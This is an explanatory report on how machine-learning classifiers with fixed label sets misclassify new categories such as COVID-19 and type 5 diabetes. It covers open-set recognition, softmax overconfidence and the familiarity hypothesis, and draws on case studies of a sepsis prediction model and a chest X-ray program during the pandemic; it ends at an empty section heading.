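# Fixed categories and new kinds: what classifiers do when the world acquires a category they were never given

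## What a fixed set of categories is, and how the world outgrows it

A classifier is a computer program that takes an input, such as a chest X-ray, and assigns it to a category, such as "tuberculosis" or "normal". Most classifiers today are built with machine learning. People collect examples, experts label each one with the correct category, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match most of the labels. The categories that the program can output are its label set. The builders choose the label set before training begins, and it stays the same unless someone extends it.

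New categories can appear in the world after the label set is fixed. When a new disease emerges, the program still gives every X-ray of a patient who has it a label already in its set. A program that must assign every input a label from its set is a closed-set classifier. In this report, a new kind is a category that exists in the world but not in the label set.

### Where the list comes from

People choose the set of categories a classifier uses. In their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) write that tasks "are not inherent to the data; they are always defined by humans", and that a different set of classes makes a different task. One of their examples is ImageNet, a collection of about 14.2 million labelled photographs in 21,841 categories from WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. Most researchers use a subset with 1,000 categories, and a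 classifier trained on that subset cannot output any of the other 20,000 or so. People who build medical classifiers similarly start from diseases that doctors already name, and they usually drop the ones with too few examples in their archive.

A neural network classifier's list of categories is fixed at training because its final layer computes one raw number, called a logit, for each category. A formula then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A classifier trained on eight categories has no logit for a ninth. Adding a spare one in advance would not help, because training sets the connections behind each logit from labelled examples, and there would be no examples to train it on. The list can be extended later, but Zhou (2022) points out in *Open-environment Machine Learning* that updating a network on the new data alone can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of accuracy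 on the old classes, while frequently retraining on all the data ever received can require unmanageable amounts of computation and storage.

### The closed-set assumption

The training data are pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as the pixels of an X-ray, and y is its correct label, a number in {1, ..., K}. K is the size of the label set. Training produces a function f that maps any input to one of these K numbers. The closed-set assumption is that every input given to f after training also has its true label in {1, ..., K}.

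The assumption fails when an input's true y is not one of the K categories. The function still returns a number from 1 to K, which is wrong for that input. Better training on the K categories can't fix this because none of them is correct. Zhou gives the example of a sensor network that monitors a forest for disease. Its builders can hardly list every disease in advance, because an insect pest new to the region may bring one that nobody there has seen.

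Some versions of the assumption are stronger. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) states it as training and testing data sharing the same labels and the same feature space. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a "closed-world assumption" that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. This combines two assumptions, that no new categories will appear and that the old ones will keep looking the same. Either can fail without the other, so it helps to distinguish several kinds of change.

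### Four kinds of change

A new disease can appear after a classifier's list of categories is fixed, as COVID-19 did. In 2018 no archive held an X-ray of a patient with it, so even the most careful builder could not have put it on the list.

Type 5 diabetes, a form linked to chronic undernutrition, was described decades before it had an agreed name. *Type 5 Diabetes Mellitus* (Şahin Anılgan and Atar‐Uğurlu, 2026) traces it to a 1955 description of young, underweight patients in Jamaica. The World Health Organization made malnutrition-related diabetes a category in 1985 but demoted it in 1999 for lack of evidence, and the International Diabetes Federation recognised it as type 5 in April 2025. A classifier trained to separate type 1 from type 2 misclassifies these patients as one or the other, as doctors often do. Patients labelled type 1 get standard insulin doses, which can cause a fatal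 drop in blood sugar because their bodies remain sensitive to insulin, and patients labelled type 2 get tablets that often fail to work.

The boundary of type 5 diabetes is still unclear. Critics cited by Şahin Anılgan and Atar‐Uğurlu call the definition circular, because uncontrolled diabetes can itself make people thin. The International Diabetes Federation's *IDF launches new type 5 diabetes working group* (2025) announced a group to write formal diagnostic criteria, so the category was named before it had them. Chen and Lu (2026), in *Type 5 diabetes mellitus*, still describe the boundaries as incompletely defined and many patients as classified under lean type 2. Anyone adding the category to a model now would have trouble labelling the training examples.

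**Training data can leave out a disease that is already known.** The ISIC 2019 challenge, a public contest in classifying skin lesion images, supplied 25,331 training images in eight categories. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, the 8,238 test images included 2,047 in a ninth category, "unknown", that was absent from the training data. A closed-set classifier that never confused any of the eight would therefore score 75% on the full test. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* reports results on the 6,191 test images that are not in the unknown category. That is a fair test of how well a model separates the eight, but it leaves out the quarter of the images that the model would have to get wrong.

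Geng and colleagues measure how open a problem is with a formula: 1 − √(2 × N_train / (N_train + N_test)), where N_train and N_test are the numbers of categories in training and testing. A score of zero means the problem is fully closed. The skin-lesion contest, with eight categories in training and nine in testing, scores about 0.03, which looks almost closed. But the formula ignores how many patients fall into each category, so it is a poor guide to how often a deployed model will fail.

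Pneumonia may look different in images from a hospital's new X-ray machine, but the correct label is still in the label set. This change in the appearance of the inputs is called covariate shift, and it is common. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, 81% of which lost accuracy on external data. The paper attributes this to differences in scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations together, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the scanner.

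*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. In what it calls semantic shift, the label probabilities change but the distribution of inputs does not. This second definition fits type 5 diabetes very well, because the same thin young patients arrive with the same blood results and only the correct diagnosis has changed. It fits COVID-19 less well, because a new disease also changes which patients arrive and what their lungs look like. Yang and colleagues allow for this, noting that a shift in the labels naturally brings a shift in the inputs.

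Real events can also mix the kinds. Hospitals began to use new diagnosis codes during the pandemic, and *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* reports that prediction models trained on earlier codes got worse from 2020 onwards. The new disease affected these models through their inputs, presumably even when they had no reason to output a diagnosis of it.

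Each case needs a different remedy because something different is missing. For the new X-ray machine, the builder wants the same answers even though the images look different, and more varied training images may be enough. For an omitted skin disease, examples exist and someone has to collect them. For type 5 diabetes, the patients are already in the records under another name, and specialists have to relabel them, sometimes without the tests that would confirm the diagnosis. A disease that is really new has no examples or name at first, so someone has to notice that certain inputs are unfamiliar, establish that they belong together, and gather confirmed cases before training can start.

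A team that mistakes a new scanner for a new disease may train a category that means "images from machine B". If it mistakes a new disease for a scanner problem, it may train the model to ignore the signs of that disease. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes a similar point about systems that keep learning. The possible responses include cleaning up the input, discarding it, and retraining, and the right one can vary even within a single type of shift.

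This report is mainly about diseases that did not exist before. It also covers reclassified diseases once a medical body has changed the categories, because a model already in use then needs much the same update. Omitted diseases matter mostly as stand-ins for new ones. Nobody can test a detector on a disease that doesn't exist yet, so researchers leave some known categories out of training and check whether the detector flags them as unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues describe the textbook version, in which a model trains on six of the ten handwritten digits and then encounters the other four as unknowns. Covariate shift matters here chiefly because it can cause false alarms.

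### From Hume to Wuhan

Vega (2021), in *From Hume to Wuhan*, connects the failure to a philosophical argument David Hume made in 1739. Hume argued that reason alone cannot take anyone from observed cases to unobserved ones, because the step also requires assuming that nature continues uniformly. Vega regards a trained model as an inductive machine that depends on the same assumption, so it performs well on new data as long as they resemble the old.

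Vega then applies this to models of respiratory disease built before December 2019. Their training data covered only a small part of the possible diseases and did not include COVID-19, so the models could not diagnose it from any X-ray, however clear. More images from before the outbreak would not have helped, since they would all have shown other conditions. Vega adds that because the probabilities over the label set must sum to one, cutting the list from all lung diseases to a handful artificially raises the probabilities of those that remain.

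Vega argues that doctors who had not heard of the disease could not diagnose it either, and he cites patients whose symptoms passed for a common cold or measles. This seems right about naming the disease, but a doctor can also answer "pneumonia of unknown cause", which a closed-set classifier can't. In Vega's own history, Dr Zhang Jixian treated early patients in Wuhan who had such a pneumonia. CT scans showed changes unlike those of any known viral pneumonia, and genetic sequencing then tied the virus to coronaviruses that circulate in bats. A doctor can also withdraw a diagnosis when a new kind of evidence comes in. Vega calls this defeasible reasoning, as when people infer that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, and give up the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

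Vega concludes that classifiers which assign a chest X-ray to one of a few lung diseases cannot move into clinical practice, however accurate they are. The argument from induction doesn't support so broad a conclusion. It shows that such a model will misclassify a new disease, but the model could still be useful for the old ones until a new one appears. Vega also has separate grounds, including that a patient can have two lung diseases at once. The paper also notes that the signs of COVID-19 on X-rays and CT scans overlap with those of other viral infections, including H1N1 influenza, SARS and MERS. This may matter more to anyone hoping to detect a new disease from images, because a method that uses only the image cannot find a difference the image doesn't contain.

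### What the problem is called

One name for this problem is "ontological rigidity", which *Ontology in AI*, a personal essay drafted with the help of AI, uses for a medical system that has no category for a disease discovered after training. The phrase is apt because an ontology is an account of what kinds of things exist, but it does not seem to be an established term in machine learning, and it makes a poor search term.

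Formal ontology, the discipline of designing category systems, has long used "rigidity" in a different sense. In *Conceptual Analysis of Lexical Taxonomies*, a property is rigid if it is necessarily essential to everything that has it. "Person" is rigid, while "student" is anti-rigid because every student could have been a non-student. *An Ontology for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) still uses this sense when it checks each of its classes for rigidity.

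Technical work on this problem goes by other names, including open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Open-set recognition means classifying the known classes while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. Geng and colleagues warn against confusing it with the older "reject option", which lets a classifier decline uncertain inputs but still assumes that every class is known. OOD detection means spotting inputs that come from a different source than the training data. For classifiers, the two tasks are nearly the same, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) attributes the main difference to how researchers set up their benchmarks. Wang and colleagues ran methods from each field on the other's tests and found that methods that did well on one field's tests tended to do well on the other's, so it is worth searching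 both literatures.

Class-incremental learning means adding classes to a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Zhou observes that this work has mostly assumed the new class is already identified. This leaves open how to get from the single inputs that a detector flags as strange to the confirmed category and labelled examples needed to update the model.

### Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

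Three measures come up throughout this literature. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a new disease and 900 have diseases in the label set.

| | New disease | Known disease |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the patient | 80 | 90 |
| Detector does not flag the patient | 20 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. Both figures depend on which group an author counts as positive. Yang and colleagues describe a convention in which the familiar inputs are the positives, which would give the same table a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

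Both figures depend on a threshold. Most detectors compute a novelty score for each input, a number meant to be higher the less familiar the input is, and flag every input that scores above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases of the new disease but raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is called the AUROC.

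The AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three patients with the new disease score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four with known diseases score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The new-disease patient scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

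Diagnostic models get AUROC scores too, with the disease as the positive class. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUROC on outside data. A loss of that size means that, when comparing a patient who has the disease with one who doesn't, the algorithm ranks the two in the wrong order in at least one more pair out of every ten.

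## Why a classifier puts a new kind into an old category

A neural network that classifies X-rays works in two stages. The first stage, the encoder, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features. Each feature measures how strongly some pattern appears, such as a cloudy patch at the base of a lung, although many learned patterns have no simple description. The second stage is the final layer, which computes the logit for each class by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the results. For class k, with features z₁ to z_m, the logit is:

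ℓ_k = w_k1 × z₁ + ... + w_km × z_m + b_k

Training sets the weights w and the constant b (the "bias"). A feature counts in favour of the class if its weight is positive and against it if its weight is negative.

### What softmax discards

Softmax is the formula that turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / (exp(ℓ₁) + ... + exp(ℓ_K))

Here exp(ℓ) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power ℓ. The exponentials are positive, and dividing by their total makes the probabilities sum to one. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

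Suppose a classifier with three classes computes the logits in the first row of this table for an X-ray. The other rows show what happens when the logits change.

| | Normal | Bacterial pneumonia | Viral pneumonia | Probability of viral pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 94.3% |
| 4 subtracted from each | −3.5 | −2 | 1 | 94.3% |
| Each doubled | 1 | 4 | 10 | 99.7% |
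| Each halved | 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 | 75.3% |

In the first row the exponentials are 1.65, 7.39 and 148.41. They add up to 157.45, so viral pneumonia gets 148.41/157.45, or 94.3%. In the second row the evidence for every class is weaker, but the probabilities are the same because subtracting 4 from each logit divides every exponential by about 55, and this factor cancels out.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it compares the known classes with one another and discards how well any of them fits. If an X-ray of a new disease fits viral pneumonia badly and the other two classes even worse, softmax can give viral pneumonia the same 94.3% probability as it would for a textbook case.

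*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) writes this as a conditional probability. The network models p(y | x, y ∈ F), the probability of each label given the image and assuming that the true label is in the set F of known classes. The probability that the patient has viral pneumonia is this number multiplied by the probability that the patient's condition is in F. If half the patients with X-rays like this one have a new disease, the 94.3% becomes about 47%. The network has no estimate of the probability that the condition is in F, because every training example came from a known class.

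Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, point out that the standard training objective stays the same when a constant is added to all the logits. Training therefore doesn't reward a network for making its logits high when a known class fits well and low when none does.

### Which old category wins

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their logits are equal. Together, these boundaries divide the whole space of possible features among the known classes. The classifier therefore assigns a new kind to the class whose region contains its features, even if those features are far from every training example.

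Suppose a classifier learns to separate two species in Fisher's iris data, a classic set of flower measurements, by petal length. Versicolor petals average about 4.3 cm and virginica petals about 5.6 cm, so the boundary falls near 5 cm. A third species, setosa, has petals of about 1.5 cm, which puts it on the versicolor side, much farther from the boundary than real versicolor flowers. A standard classifier would therefore call setosa flowers versicolor, with more confidence than it has in most real versicolor flowers. Yet as Dietterich and Guyer note, setosa flowers are obvious outliers to anyone who plots the measurements.

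The category a classifier picks may not be the one a doctor would call most similar, because training places the boundaries only to separate the known classes. Suppose in the training archive bacterial pneumonia usually clouds part of one lung and viral pneumonia clouds both. The network can then separate the two mainly by how far the cloudiness spreads. It would label a new bacterial infection that clouded both lungs as viral, even if a doctor with the blood tests thought it closest to the other bacterial pneumonias.

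The deciding feature may not even be medical. Mucsányi and colleagues distinguish causal cues, such as the body of a car in a photograph, from spurious ones, such as the highway behind it. Ordinary training doesn't stop a model from relying on a spurious cue that correlates with the label in the training data. If most of the viral cases in an archive were X-rayed in bed with portable machines, a model might label a new disease viral only because its patients were X-rayed the same way.

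A classifier can also spread a new kind over many categories. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, tested two ImageNet-trained networks on microscope images and pictures of rangoli, a South Asian floor art. Neither is an ImageNet class. The networks assigned the images of each to many unrelated labels, and the networks' internal features varied much more from image to image than for cats, dogs or cars. If a classifier spread cases of a new disease over many diagnoses in this way, a hospital watching for a jump in any one diagnosis could miss it.

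However, the study used only about 100 images of each concept, and rangoli resembles anything in ImageNet much less than a new pneumonia resembles an old one. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which a network confuses a new kind with a known relative at high confidence. Lang and colleagues trained networks on 745 bird species and tested them on species they had left out. When a new species belonged to the same genus as a known one, the highest logit separated new from known with an AUROC of only 0.68, compared with 0.75 in a similar test with insects. More distantly related species were generally easier to tell apart from known ones. None of these tests used medical images, but a new respiratory virus seems more like a new species in a known genus than like rangoli.

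### Why confidence can grow with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network eventually becomes more confident, rather than less, as inputs get further from anything in its training data.

A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Once it is settled which units are on and which are off, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. There are finitely many combinations of on and off, so the space of inputs splits into finitely many regions, each with its own linear formula. The regions are also convex, which means that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it. The proof then goes as follows:

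1. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The point αx moves away from the origin in a straight line.
2. The line cannot leave a region and come back, because the regions are convex. There are only finitely many of them, so from some point on the line stays in one region for good.
3. Inside that region every logit is a constant plus a slope times α.
4. The class with the steepest slope overtakes all the others, and its lead grows without limit. Its softmax probability therefore approaches 100%.

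Suppose that in the last region the logit for bacterial pneumonia is 2 + 0.5α and the logit for viral pneumonia is 1 + 0.6α. At α = 10 the logits are equal, and each class gets a probability of 50%. At α = 50 viral pneumonia leads by 4 and gets 98.2%. At α = 100 it leads by 9 and gets 99.99%. The probability of viral pneumonia rises as the image moves further from the training data, even though the image shows no new sign of a virus.

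The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same set of slopes in any region. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak because it is hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it. The words "almost any" exclude the rare directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope.

The theorem has limited relevance to new diseases because it needs inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values have a fixed range, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. An X-ray of a new disease lies inside that range and is probably close to the X-rays of old ones. The theorem also covers only piecewise linear networks. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, an older design that scores inputs by their distance from the training examples, instead give every class nearly the same probability when an input is far from the data.

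Their experiments are more relevant to realistic images. They first multiplied random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the median multiplier was only 1.5. They then forced the multiplied images back into the valid pixel range, but ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them, so limiting the range doesn't remove the problem.

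They also tested ordinary networks on images from other collections. The digit network had an average confidence of 99.1% on digits it hadn't seen before, 82.1% on handwritten letters, 65.4% on pictures of clothing and 46.3% on noise. On these sets, confidence was higher the more the images looked like digits. A second network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, averaged 94.9% confidence on its own test images and 76.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with other categories.

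Confidence was therefore lower on new kinds than on known ones, but often not by enough to tell them apart. For the second network, a confidence threshold that let through 95% of the familiar photographs would also let through 71.5% of the CIFAR-100 ones.

Hein and colleagues then trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise, including noise deliberately altered to raise the confidence. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%, and the second network's confidence on ordinary noise fell to that level from 82.5%. Its confidence on CIFAR-100 stayed at 76.4%. The training fixed the problem for inputs that resemble no known class but not for inputs that resemble one, which is discouraging for anyone worried about a new disease.

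### Why good calibration doesn't help

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 90% of the cases where it is 90% confident. Developers check this on test cases with known labels, so good calibration does not guarantee that the confidence scores are accurate for kinds of cases the test didn't include.

A calibration guarantee covers only the kinds of cases in the test. Suppose a model is 90% confident about each of 1,000 patients with known diseases and is right about 900 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. Then 250 patients with a new disease arrive, and the model is 90% confident about each of them too, but wrong every time. Its accuracy over all 1,250 patients falls to 72%. The original test could not have shown this, because none of the patients in it had the new disease.

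Adjusting the probabilities cannot completely solve this. A closed-set classifier is always wrong on a new kind, so its confidence would have to be zero to be calibrated. But its confidence is the highest of K probabilities that sum to one, so it is always at least 1/K, or one third with three classes.

The usual fix for an overconfident network is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on known cases. With T = 2, the 94.3% in the pneumonia example becomes 75.3%, as in the last row of the table. The same T is applied to the logits for a new disease, though it may not suit them. Hein and colleagues add that temperature scaling can't remove the high confidence far from the training data, because for any fixed T, moving further out eventually makes the lead as large as it was before scaling. They also cite earlier work on disease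 detection in which methods that calibrate well on familiar inputs could not identify unfamiliar ones.

Calibration is still useful among known diseases, where it helps a doctor to know whether diagnoses given 90% probability are right 90% of the time. In the lecture course *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2021) puts calibrated probabilities under "closed world" and leaves the detection of new categories to a separate lecture on the "open world". That division seems right. In *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2020) say that researchers have known for decades that networks can produce meaningless predictions on unknown inputs, and complain that benchmarks for systems that keep learning usually avoid the issue.

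### The familiarity hypothesis

A classifier's confidence on a new kind is often too high, but it tends to be lower than on a known one. To explain this, Dietterich and Guyer propose the familiarity hypothesis. They argue that networks respond mainly to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. A network learns features that help to separate the known classes. An object of a new kind triggers fewer of them, so fewer positive terms enter the sum for each logit, and the highest logit drops. Nothing in the network responds to what is new about the object, because no training example led it to learn that pattern.

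In one experiment, a network was trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and tested on all ten. Images from the six known categories had on average about 10 features with a value above 1, and images from the other four had about 6.

This could still have been an effect of the background, so they ran a second experiment on photographs in which the outline of each object was marked. The network learned eight categories, including dogs, boats and trains, while seven others, including cats and cars, served as new kinds. To find which features responded to the object, they blurred only the object in each known photograph and checked which features' values fell. They then measured how much each type of feature contributed to the drop in the highest logit on 857 photographs of new kinds. In the photograph with the lowest top logit, the total drop was about 7.5, and 6.2 of that came from features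 that normally respond to the object and count in favour of the class. These features also accounted for nearly all the variation among the 857 photographs.

In the photographs that the detector rated least novel, however, these features were more active than they usually are for known objects. A new kind can fit an old category better than the average member of that category does, and in that case a method that detects novelty by a lack of familiarity will miss it.

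Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

- **The highest logit should detect new kinds better than a distance measure that gives every class the same view of the features.** On CIFAR-10 the highest logit reached an AUROC of 0.883, and the distance measure, called the Mahalanobis method, reached 0.597. The gap was also large on the four other tests. This fits the hypothesis, but a distance measure could do badly for other reasons too.
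- **Hiding part of a known object should make it look new.** Blurring the known objects reduced the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, which is close to guessing. The detector was weak on these photographs to begin with.
- **Training on extra categories should help, because it produces more informative features.** With ten known categories from CIFAR-100, adding 80 others to the training raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. Images of new kinds still triggered fewer features than known ones.

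In the first set of tests, using the highest softmax probability instead of the highest logit made little difference. It lowered the AUROC from 0.883 to 0.878 on CIFAR-10, and the largest loss on any of the five tests was about 0.03. The difference was smaller than the pneumonia example might suggest because, in the trained networks, the weights connecting any one feature to the different classes added up to almost zero. When the features weaken, the logits therefore mostly move closer together, as in the "halved" row of the table, which changes the softmax probabilities. The probabilities would stay the same if all the logits dropped by the same amount.

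If the hypothesis is right, a wire or a badly positioned arm that hides part of a lung could make an ordinary case look new. Dietterich and Guyer also expect a new object to go undetected when a familiar one is in the same picture, because the familiar one triggers all the usual features. A chest X-ray classifier could therefore miss the new disease in a patient who also has a familiar one.

Later work mostly supports the idea, though much of it tests something slightly different. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that features also shrink when familiar categories appear in unfamiliar forms, such as rotated digits or noisy photographs. As the features shrink, the biases dominate the logits, and the predictions drift towards the frequencies of the labels in the training data. If 60% of the training X-rays were normal, the predicted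 probability that a very strange X-ray is normal would drift towards 60%. So for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data, the classifier may choose the most common category.

Kang and colleagues found this pattern across eight datasets of images and text, with exceptions such as images altered to fool the network. Nearly all their tests were of covariate shift, so they don't show that a new disease would have the same effect. The result is compatible with the ReLU theorem because the theorem describes inputs that grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed images in ways that a camera or an artist might.

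A drift towards caution doesn't help much if the classifier has no cautious answer to give. Kang and colleagues set up a task with a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A standard classifier almost never declined, however strange the images became, because declining is never the correct label in its training data. They also trained a network to predict the reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4), so a network whose predictions drift towards each option's average reward will decline. This network declined more often as the images became stranger.

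The bird experiments of Lang and colleagues provide a further hint that the hypothesis is right. New species were generally easier to detect the more distantly they were related to the known birds, but plants and fungi were harder to detect than non-bird animals. Lang and colleagues suggest this is because plants are often in the background of bird photographs, so the network has already learned features that respond to them.

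Dietterich and Guyer think the limitation may be unavoidable when a network learns its features only from known classes. They compare it with a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised among only vertical or only horizontal stripes were later almost blind to lines in the other direction. One way around the limitation is to start with a network trained on a large outside collection, as *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) does. The early layers of such a network already respond to a wide range of patterns. The method then measures how much of an image's feature pattern the network's final output leaves unexplained, and treats a large unexplained part as a sign of something new. This can only work for a new disease if training on the outside collection made the network respond to signs of that disease.

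## What happened when COVID-19 reached models built for other diseases

In early 2020, hospitals were already using models built before COVID-19 was known, and they applied these models to COVID-19 patients along with everyone else.

Researchers measured the results for only a few of these models. The best data come from a program that predicts sepsis and one that reads chest X-rays. The sepsis model in effect outputs yes or no, and the X-ray program describes what is visible in the lungs without naming a cause, so neither is a textbook closed-set classifier with a list of rival diagnoses. COVID-19 caused much more trouble for the sepsis model than for the X-ray program.

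### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that makes organs fail. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model to predict it. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The model is a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of facts from the patient's record. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold.

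Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, measured how COVID-19 affected the number of sepsis alerts. They collected the model's scores from November 2019 to April 2020 at 24 hospitals in four health systems, based in Ann Arbor, New York, Boston and St Louis. They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of the first COVID-19 case, set the alert threshold at 6, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

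| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

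The share of patients with an alert stayed at 9% or 10% in the eight weeks before the first case and had reached 21% three weeks after it. By then, there were 43% more alerts per day than in the week that began three weeks before the first case, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

The share rose partly because the hospitals had fewer patients. They had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. In the week that began seven days after the first case, the share rose to 11% while the number of alerts fell slightly, so the rise came entirely from the drop in patients. In the later weeks, that drop could have raised the share to at most 14%, which assumes that the hospitals lost only patients without alerts and that the original 953 alerts a day continued among the remaining 6,634 patients. The share actually reached 21%, which took another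 410 alerts a day that cancelled operations can't explain. Most of these presumably came from patients with COVID-19, but the study did not separate the alerts by diagnosis.

The increase was fairly consistent among the larger hospitals and more mixed among the smaller ones. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts from the model, and the university paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. A pause like this also stops alerts for patients with ordinary bacterial sepsis, and the study doesn't report how patients fared without them. Michigan later resumed the alerts and used the original model until it moved to an updated version in 2024.

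Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure whether the extra alerts were right, and they were not clearly wrong. Severe COVID-19 is an infection that can make organs fail, which is roughly the definition of sepsis. The study cites earlier work in which more than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. An alert about one of them could have been a useful warning even though the model was built for a different disease.

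The alerts may also have been unreliable. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the original model with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who gave a COVID-19 patient antibiotics as a precaution may have raised the patient's score without the patient getting any sicker. The 43% is therefore a solid measure of extra work for the staff, but it can't be read as a count of errors.

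Epic released the updated version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the original at all four health systems. But at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The test data begin in August 2023, so they provide little evidence about how the new version would react to another new disease.

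### A chest X-ray program that reports findings

Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, sold by the South Korean company Lunit, scores a chest X-ray for ten findings, which are things visible in the image rather than the diseases that cause them. One of the ten is "consolidation", a cloudy area where something other than air fills part of the lung. Many kinds of pneumonia cause consolidation, so the program still has a correct label for a lung clouded by a new virus. This is an argument for choosing categories that describe what is visible in the image.

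Becker, Decker and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, tested the program on 948 patients who came to University Hospital Augsburg in Germany with respiratory symptoms during the first two waves of 2020. Laboratory tests confirmed COVID-19 in 569 of them. Two radiologists who did not know the test results examined the X-rays together and decided which showed pneumonia. The researchers compared these decisions with the program's consolidation score, counting a score of 15 or more out of 100 as positive.

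| | Radiologists saw pneumonia | Radiologists saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Program flagged the X-ray | 534 | 132 |
| Program did not flag it | 26 | 256 |
| Total | 560 | 388 |

The program had a sensitivity of 95.4%, a specificity of 66.0% and an AUROC of 0.923. The radiologists looked again at the 132 false alarms and still saw no infection. The program may have flagged some of them because of partly collapsed lung tissue or a large collection of fluid around the lung, which can itself need urgent treatment. The 26 missed X-rays all showed only slight changes. Becker and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have called these pneumonia partly because they expected to see a lot of it in a pandemic.

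The 95.4% measures how often the program agreed with radiologists that an X-ray showed pneumonia, not the share of COVID-19 patients that the program identified. The radiologists saw no sign of pneumonia in 168 of the 569 patients with COVID-19.

The published counts don't show exactly how many of the 569 patients with COVID-19 the program flagged, but the number must be between 375 and 533, or 66% to 94%. The radiologists saw pneumonia in 401 of these patients, and the program missed 26 X-rays with pneumonia in the whole study, so it flagged at least 375. The total would be 533 if it flagged all 401 and all 132 of its false alarms were also patients with COVID-19.

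The radiologists had trouble naming the cause too. They sorted the X-rays by how well each one fitted COVID-19, which typically shows as cloudy areas in both lungs, mainly towards the edges. Among the patients with visible pneumonia, this pattern identified 36% of the COVID-19 cases, with a specificity of 87%. Also counting a similar pattern in one lung raised the sensitivity to about 50% and lowered the specificity to 73%. The radiologists knew that the disease existed and what to look for. A program with a "COVID-19" category would have faced the same overlap between the images, so the missing category probably mattered less here than one might expect.

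### The Korean study

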